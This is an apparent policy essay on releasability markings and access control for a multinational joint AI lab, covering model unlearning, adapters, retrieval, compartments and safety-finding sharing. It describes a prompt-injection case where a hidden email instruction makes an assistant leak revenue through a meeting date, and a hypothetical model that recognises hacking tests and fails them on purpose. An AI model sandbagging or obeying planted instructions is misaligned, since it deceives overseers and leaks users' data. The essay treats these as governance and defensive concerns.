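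Researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on the English Wikipedia. Their method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 to 6 per cent. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles. A model that had learned biology and then had it removed by a standard method needed 13 million.

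The method also works when some documents lack a label. In a test on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million words and word fragments. After they removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the remaining model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish words and fragments. Once labelled examples have established where Spanish belongs, what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish mostly ends up there too. This matters because people often leave out required markings, as the Pentagon's inspectors found.

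*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to many versions at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject and trains everything in a single run. The operator can then switch on any combination of modules. The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training five separate models would have taken five times as much compute. The results held up in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained only one model at each of the largest sizes.

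Roland and colleagues score a restricted model by the share of ordinary training that would give the same performance. A score of 0.6 on virology means the restricted version predicts virology text as well as a normal model did after 60 per cent of its training. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for filtering out the labelled documents. Even a perfect filter doesn't bring the score to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any subject. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen one category still scored 0.65 on it.

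These experiments test whether a model has lost a broad ability, but release lists usually protect particular facts, and a single leaked sentence would hardly change an average over thousands of documents. GRAM also trains its shared weights on some restricted data, because this improves performance. In the 800-million-parameter model, about half of the batches of restricted data updated those weights. Under a strict intersection rule, the shared weights would therefore inherit every restriction, whereas FlexOlmo's public part would not.

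The attacks were also modest. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing abilities with about half a million words and fragments of text per subject, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. A member government could certainly mount a larger attack. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, or how well it works at the scale of the leading models.

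Some subjects may be too entangled to separate. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to divide a model's parameters cleanly by permission without harming its general abilities. GRAM's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for subjects as distinct as virology and Lisp, but it may be true of two members' research on the same subject, which a joint lab would often have.

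### One version per user

A lab can produce versions with less computing by leaving a general model unchanged and training small add-ons, called adapters, for different sets of data. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) sort an organisation's data into security domains, each with one set of access rules. A login system outside the model checks who the user is and selects the adapter, so the user can't switch to another one by prompting the model.

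The researchers tried three arrangements on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Giving each domain its own adapter worked for people with access to one domain, but averaging the effects of several adapters made performance collapse beyond two domains. Merging the adapters into one was more robust, though performance still fell as the number of adapters grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains gave the best results but required the most training, because n domains have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

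A joint lab might need fewer versions than that figure suggests. If each member worked alone, eight members would need at most eight adapters, each trained on everything that member may see. The number grows when people from different countries work together, since a German-Polish team needs a version limited to what both countries may read. Eight members can form 255 groups, although most of those groups would never work together.

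Jayaraman and colleagues also propose a way to check the result. An auditor logs in as one user and asks a question about that user's data, then logs in as somebody without access and asks the same question. If the answers are equally good, the separation has failed. An inspector for a joint lab could run this test without reading the weights, but would have to think of the right questions.

Developers can also train a single model to refuse questions according to the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares several ways of doing this and finds that models persistently answer some people they should refuse and refuse some they should answer. Refusals give no protection against a member that holds the weights, because the member can remove them with a little further training. Adapters are safer against such a member, provided the lab hands over only the ones that member is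 allowed to have.

### Keeping the documents outside the weights

The lab could also train its model only on material that every member may see and keep everything else in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If Canada withdraws Australia's access to a document, the system stops retrieving it for Australian users, and the model's weights don't have to change.

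Ordinary retrieval systems look for the documents closest in meaning to the question. *AGL-1* (2026) argues that they must also check whether the user may have each document for the purpose at hand, and record why they allowed or refused access. The record would give an originator a list of every time somebody used its information, which it doesn't have when a partner's analyst reads a paper report.

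Checking only what the person asking is allowed to see isn't enough. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains a hidden instruction for her AI assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds the figure, $7 million, in her files and suggests 7 May. Alice is allowed to see the figure. She notices nothing odd in the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

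One proposed remedy is for the AI assistant to retrieve only documents that everyone in the exchange may read, unless the person making the request explicitly agrees to share more. If a French researcher in a joint lab asked the assistant to draft a note to a Dutch colleague, it would search only the documents open to both countries. It would use a model fine-tuned on restricted data only if that model were also open to both, and would otherwise use a general one.

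Relying on retrieval lowers the quality of a model's work. Bhatt and colleagues think that fine-tuning teaches a model a specialised field more effectively and that retrieval works better as a supplement. A model can look up last month's test result in a store, but it won't gain the skill it would get from training on ten thousand such results.

The assistant's answers also need markings. If a researcher saves a summary that the assistant wrote from five documents, the summary's release list is the intersection of those documents' lists. A lab that failed to record this could later train its next model on the summary, which would put information from the restricted documents into the weights.

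## Which findings of a joint AI lab could the markings govern?

A releasability marking would suit some of a joint lab's six kinds of material much better than others. Four tests help to show which:

- Can the lab end a member's access later? If it can, a mistaken release does limited damage.
- Can the lab split off a useful part? A member that may not have everything can then still have something.
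- Can a person carry the material away in memory? If so, controls on files and doors won't contain it.
- Does withholding the material endanger other members? A wrong refusal may then do more harm than a wrong release.

No published scheme sorts a joint lab's material in this way, so the answers below are an extrapolation.

| Material | Can access end later? | Can a useful part be split off? | Can a person memorise it? | Does withholding it endanger members? |
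|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes for hosted use, no for a copy | Yes: hosted use, or a version without the restricted parts | No | Rarely |
| Algorithmic insights | No | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Training data | Yes, until somebody copies it or trains a model on it | Yes, document by document | Only small pieces | Rarely |
| Capability test results | No | Yes: the result without the method | The main result | Sometimes |
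| Safety and incident findings | No | Usually: the warning without the details | The main point | Often |
| Security arrangements | Partly, by changing them | Yes: an inspector's verdict | Partly | Sometimes |

Training data and security arrangements are the easiest to govern with markings. A set of medical questions is like any other document until the lab trains a model on it, so its owner can attach a release list and change the list later. A member worried about the locks at another member's data centre mainly needs to know whether they are good, which an inspector can confirm without sharing the floor plan. If the plan leaks anyway, the lab can change the locks, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked training method.

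### Using a model and holding its weights

Letting members use a hosted model resembles DISPLAY ONLY, because they don't receive a copy, whereas giving them the weights is a full release.

The resemblance is imperfect because a user can save thousands of answers from a hosted model and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up its security measures after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. A joint lab would therefore have to limit and monitor its members' queries as well as decide which members may send them.

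Anyone with access to a copy of the weights could leak it, through carelessness or on purpose. In January 2024 a language model with 70 billion parameters leaked from the French company Mistral. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay on security at AI labs, cites reports that Mistral had shared the full model with a few other companies and that an employee of one of them leaked it. The essay recommends that auditors examine models in secure reading rooms. A joint lab could offer such a room to a member that wants to check a model for faults but doesn't need its own copy. A similar arrangement might have met part of Britain's complaint about the F-35's software.

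Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). If a member is allowed to have a model but not the method that produced it, the lab has to consider how much of the method an expert could work out from the weights.

### An insight that fits in a sentence

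Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. "Attention", the central mechanism in today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a conversation at a party. A stolen model is useful immediately. A thief needs chips and engineers to use a stolen method, but the method can then improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

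AI companies protect such knowledge with compartments, groups of people who are the only ones allowed to know about a project. The RAND study draws on the views of 20 experts. It treats compartments as the central principle and sets out five levels of protection. At the second level, a company tells only the teams that need to know. At the third, it gives each compartment a codeword, a membership list and its own confidentiality agreement.

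The fourth level is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Encryption separates the compartments, so even the engineers who run the computers don't have the access to other teams' files that Teixeira abused. Staff must report relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. At the fifth level they may discuss the most sensitive work only in approved, isolated buildings.

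Companies had little guidance before the RAND study came out in July 2026. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that they were probably neglecting the security of algorithmic secrets more than the security of weights. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) still called the field "significantly underdeveloped".

OpenAI had nevertheless restricted some internal information by 2025. SiliconANGLE, summarising a report in the *Financial Times*, describes a system called "tenting", under which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or take part in its conversations. The company also introduced fingerprint scans, kept some systems offline and blocked unapproved internet connections. During work on its o1 model, only approved staff could discuss the model in shared parts of the office, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored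 foreign threats*. Tenting therefore covered speech as well as files, whereas a marking on a document limits what people say only if they remember it when they talk.

These measures slowed work across teams. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later began giving people access to the specific things they needed. Intelligence agencies made the same shift, from controlling access to whole networks to controlling access to single paragraphs, and OpenAI seems to have made it within about a year.

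Insiders can still leak what a compartment protects. A US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the case in arguing for vetting closer to that required for a government clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a newer risk, that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might show one team another team's secrets.

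A joint lab would find it harder than a company does to restrict findings, because it may need to keep them from a government whose citizens work there. Suppose a Dutch, a German and a Polish researcher together discover a better way to train models, and Germany wants to keep it from Poland. The Polish researcher already knows the method, so her government only has to ask her for it. She could also explain it to a company in Warsaw, which could use it for years without Germany noticing.

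Originator control is therefore weak once a mixed team knows an insight. The lab in effect decides which countries will receive the insight when it chooses the team. It would be more honest to treat every country with a researcher on a project as a recipient of whatever the project finds, and to keep a country off the project if the others can't accept sharing those findings with it.

### Test results and tearlines

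Capability test results are the lab's closest equivalent to intelligence reports, because testers can usually state a result without explaining how they got it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has already worked out something close to a tearline for them. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of a biological test into what testers should publish, what they should share with trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

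Suppose testers want to know whether a model would help a novice grow a virus. They would publish the question, the kind of test, the participants' training, the overall result and a sample task with the virus's name removed. Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers would also get the detailed analysis and the full account of how an attack might proceed. If the testers found a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, they would give it only to those who have to fix the fault or guard against it.

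The right tier sometimes depends on the result. Testers would normally name the model, but the Forum advises against it if the test reveals a weakness that could seriously increase biological risks. If a joint lab followed this advice but otherwise always named its models, anyone who noticed a missing name could infer that the model was dangerous. The lab could avoid this by withholding all names for the same period after every test.

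The Forum also allows testers to share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, so that others can check the claim. This is especially relevant to a joint lab, because a member told only that "the model is safe" has no evidence to check.

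### Sharing safety findings by default

Safety and incident findings differ from the rest because withholding one can hurt a member that did nothing wrong. If the lab finds that a model deletes records of its own mistakes, every member that runs the model needs to know, including any that rank low on other release lists. The sensible default is to send all members the warning and the steps they should take.

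Even rivals have shared safety technology when they faced a common danger. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides gained from preventing an accident and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. They conclude that rivals could most safely cooperate on shared protocols and on ways of verifying AI agreements.

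The analysis also shows why a lab couldn't share everything. Some safety research makes models more capable. Training on human ratings, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful. Tests for biological or nuclear risks can contain national secrets, and a team helping to build shared software might hide a backdoor in it. These risks remain among allies, even though members of a joint lab trust each other more than Washington and Moscow did.

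The lab could let a member withhold the details of a vulnerability if it announces that it is doing so, as the UKUSA agreement required for methods. This requirement would work better for vulnerabilities than for algorithmic insights, because an announcement such as "We have found a way to make the model reveal passwords, and we are withholding the prompt until Friday" shows why the finding matters without giving the prompt away. The announcement should include an end date and the name of someone a worried member can ask.

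### Graded schemes that already exist

The American markings have been suggested for AI information before. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that companies tell governments' AI safety institutes about worrying abilities before releasing a model. The paper breaks dangerous abilities down into the simpler ones they depend on. For example, a model that schemes against its operators must first be able to reason about itself, then about the people who oversee it, and later to lie about its abilities in a test.

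The closer a finding came to the dangerous ability, the more strictly the institutes would protect it. They would warn each other when a model reached one of the steps toward that ability, if the recipient could keep the information secure. Pistillo and Stix imagine a "REL TO AISI" marking for cleared staff at all the institutes, and tearlines for recipients who need to act but aren't allowed to see the details.

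The proposal gives little detail about who would be on the list behind that marking, though somebody would have to decide whether to include China's counterpart to the institutes. Tying security to danger is also awkward in a joint lab, because the most alarming findings would reach the fewest people. The tearline is therefore the most useful part of the proposal, because it lets the lab share a warning more widely than the evidence behind it.

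Pistillo and Stix also recognise that companies may hesitate to tell a regulator about their problems. They suggest a firewall inside the European Union's AI Office, so that staff who receive such reports don't pass identifiable details to those who enforce the law. The European Future AI Initiative might need one from the start, because its founders include the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of.

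In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should give to an international network of similar institutes. She asks whether the information belongs to a company, and whether a leak would speed up rivals or harm national security. She calls definitions and testing standards "No Brainers" to share. Early safety research and detailed test methods fall into a "Gray Area" and are decided case by case. Weights, algorithmic secrets and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies are "High Trust" and stay out of the network, though the institutes might share them with a particular ally.

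In her scheme, the results of pre-release tests are High Trust until the model is released and move to the Gray Area afterwards. But a joint lab's members own the model together and would have to handle High Trust material every day, so her tiers are a better guide to what the lab should tell outsiders than to what members should share with each other. Her rules for incident reports would be too strict for members that run the same systems, although she accepts that the institutes could share less detailed versions.

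Security teams in many industries use a simpler scheme, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. Its labels set how widely recipients may share information. RED information stays with the individuals who received it, or with the people in the room. AMBER information may go to the recipient's organisation and its clients if they need it to protect themselves, while AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN information may go to the wider professional community, and CLEAR information has no limit. Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows needs the source's explicit permission.

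The protocol has no rules on storage or encryption, and FIRST, an association of incident response teams, stresses that it isn't a formal classification scheme. Its labels don't name countries, so a lab that wanted to exclude one member would have to add that as a restriction. But AMBER solves a problem that ORCON creates. A government that receives an AMBER warning may tell the water company it protects, whereas a recipient of an ORCON report needs permission before acting on it.

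Members of the Frontier Model Forum restrict how recipients may use the information they share. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The pilot covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents.

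According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the companies have exchanged security flaws, sets of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements but gives no figures, and the full agreement isn't public. The exchange is still evidence that competitors will share some bad news if they agree in advance on what the others may do with it.

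A limit on how a company uses a finding is hard to enforce. The agreement lets a company use a technique it learns from the joint lab to generate training examples that correct a known safety problem. If the technique also produces better examples for teaching mathematics, the company's engineers will find it hard not to use it when they work on mathematics.

### Who is the originator?

All the American rules depend on knowing who produced an item. In a joint lab, a French engineer might have the idea, a Canadian might write the code, and the experiment might run on German computers with British data. The lab could treat all four countries as owners, as the JOINT marking does, but then each could block release, and almost every finding would soon have several owners. Giving the rights to the country that leads the project would be simpler, but members would argue over which country leads.

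The lab should probably be the originator of what its staff find, and each member should keep control of what it brought. Britain would keep its rights over the medical data it supplied and could forbid the lab to quote it, but would have no special veto over a training method the team discovered while using the data. If a finding reveals the data, the lab would need British consent for that part and should try to write a version that leaves that part out.

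The markings could also cover findings that no national team can claim. If one of the lab's models proposes an experiment and another runs it, the originator has no nationality, but the lab still needs someone to decide who may read the result.

### Three ways to decide

If the lab is the originator, it has to decide whether a finding may go to a member that wasn't on the team, or to an outsider. The founding agreement could require every member's consent, leave the decision to a release officer the lab employs, or make release automatic after a fixed time unless a member objects.

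Requiring every member's consent gives the strongest protection but takes the longest. If each of five governments independently replies within a week four times out of five, all five reply in time to about a third of requests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The other two-thirds are delayed by busy ministries, even if no government objects to the release. This rule suits irreversible decisions that aren't urgent, such as giving a copy of the weights to a new country.

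A release officer can decide the same afternoon and will treat similar cases alike. She knows the material, whereas a ministry may have to ask the lab what a finding means. But the lab employs her and may prefer to keep quiet about its own failures, and a government that distrusts her will withhold its best material. The lab would need to record her decisions where all members can see them and let members appeal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an American government project have a board of technical experts with binding authority. A joint lab has no equivalent of the Director of National Intelligence, so it could use such a board to hear appeals.

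If members have a fixed time to object, their silence can count as agreement, as it did for the American communications intelligence board's reply to London in 1955. A busy ministry then can't hold up a finding by accident, though some findings will go out before it has read them. Objections should come with reasons and expire, or a member could turn a delay into a permanent veto by objecting again each month.

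No single rule suits all six kinds of material. A workable agreement might require everyone's consent to share copies of weights, let the officer release warnings and test results, and set a time limit on restrictions covering algorithmic insights and the withheld details of safety findings.

### A cheaper training method

Imagine a lab run by Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan under those rules. On 1 March, a team with researchers from every member country except Britain finds that training a model on its documents in a certain order takes 30 per cent less computing power. Japan asks the release officer to keep the method from Britain for now, because a British company has just hired two of the lab's engineers and might hire more.

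The officer first has to tell Britain that the finding exists. She writes, "A project has found a way to save at least a quarter of the computing power for training. The details are restricted until 1 July." She leaves out the method, ordering the documents by difficulty, and the exact saving of 30 per cent, because they would give away the finding. British engineers now know that such a saving is possible and can start looking for it.

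She chose four months because of how quickly methods improve. By RAND's figures, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the field as a whole reduces it by a further 30 per cent in about four months. This is an average, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, and that a secret method may be worth more when combined with later ones. Still, a hold of several years would probably protect very little for most of that time.

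The secret might not last even until July, and the officer can't restore it once it is out. The lab's next training run will use less electricity than planned, and British officials who help pay the bill may ask why. Or a Canadian researcher might explain the method to an old colleague in London, assuming that an ally paying a fifth of the costs already has it.

Japan could have blocked the release indefinitely if the lab had required everyone's consent, and it might have stopped sending its best people if the officer could have released the method at once. The four-month hold is a tolerable compromise, but it does little for Japan and loses some British goodwill. A rule barring engineers from joining a competitor for some months after leaving the lab would have addressed Japan's worry more directly.

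### A model that deceives its operators

In May, British and German testers at the same lab give its newest model 200 hacking tasks, and it fails most of them. When they disguise the tasks as ordinary maintenance work, the model completes 37 that it had failed. Its written reasoning shows it had recognised the test and failed on purpose. A Canadian hospital network uses the model through the lab's servers, and Japan has a licensed copy of the weights. France plans to launch a public service based on the model in a week and asks the officer to wait.

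The finding meets the condition for an immediate warning, since members are relying on test results that are now worthless. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling an urgent channel for dangerous AI abilities on CRITIC, an American system for intelligence that can't wait. CRITIC cut the average time it took such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The officer uses a channel of that kind and writes to all five governments at once:

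> Our newest model hides its hacking ability when it recognises a test. It completed 37 tasks it had deliberately failed. Treat its earlier safety scores as unreliable. Do not let it act on live systems unless a person approves each step. You may tell any organisation that uses the model. We are withholding the test tasks because a model trained on them could learn to recognise them. Your testers can examine them at the lab from Thursday. Keep this message off any system the model can read.

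The last sentence has no counterpart in the Five Eyes rules, because an intelligence report cannot read its own release list. A model may see a finding about itself while helping staff to search their email or summarise documents, and access to a record of how testers caught it may make it harder to catch again. The lab would have to withhold the finding from the model and check that no assistant built on it can open the file.

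The officer lets France object to further release of the details but not to release of the warning. If the lab had needed everyone's consent, the French request would have left the Canadian hospitals in danger for a week. Even a rule that allowed release after two days would have been too slow. The engineers can switch off access to outside systems for the model on the lab's servers but not for the Japanese copy, so patients and customers in Japan depend on how quickly officials there read the message.

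If the officer had sided with France, the testers would have needed another way to raise the alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent in which a representative speaks for the worried employee, who stays anonymous, and someone must resolve the complaint. Without such a channel, a British tester's best option would be to tell the UK government directly, which might break the lab's rules and would leave Canada and Japan uninformed.

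The lab shares the details more slowly. Each member's testers study the tasks in a secure room at the lab, repeat the experiment and look for the same behaviour in older models. Once the lab has written new tests, it can release the old ones to researchers elsewhere, who may find the same behaviour in their own models.

### The case against grading

Both examples could be used to argue against grades among members. Britain got the training method late for the sake of a small advantage, and the warning was valuable because it went to everyone. A lab that shared everything with all its members would also need fewer officials, lists and appeals.

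Grading slows research, as OpenAI's staff found. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable constraints from the third of their five levels upwards, with the top two reshaping how an organisation works. Nobody seems to have measured the slowdown well. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how much secure facilities slow government projects as an open research question.

Withholding findings from a member country breeds resentment. A country that pays a fifth of the lab's costs and receives notices about findings it can't read will wonder what else it is missing. Its scientists may then hold back their own ideas, and the other countries will be unable to detect it.

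The most serious objection to compartments is that they hide dangers. *AI Integrity* suggests dividing the work of cleaning training data so that one team looks for spam, another looks for hidden messages, and no single insider understands the whole process. An attacker inside either team would learn less, but an honest engineer who would otherwise have noticed a gap between the two filters will miss it. The paper concedes that such separation has downsides.

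Supporters of grading can reply that some states would not join without it. A government with valuable data or a leading company could stay outside and share nothing with the members. Thurnherr similarly argues that companies may stop confiding in a safety institute that passes on their secrets too freely. The Forum also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear that it will help competitors or expose them to penalties. Thurnherr also sees a scientific reason for some separation, since groups that share everything may all adopt the same method and make the same mistake.

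This reply is persuasive for findings a member brings into the lab, because the member could keep them at home. It is weaker for discoveries a joint team makes with joint money, since a state that stayed out would not have those either. It is weakest for safety findings. A member that insists on hiding a fault from others running the same model exposes them to a risk they can't see, and they might reasonably decide to go ahead without that member.
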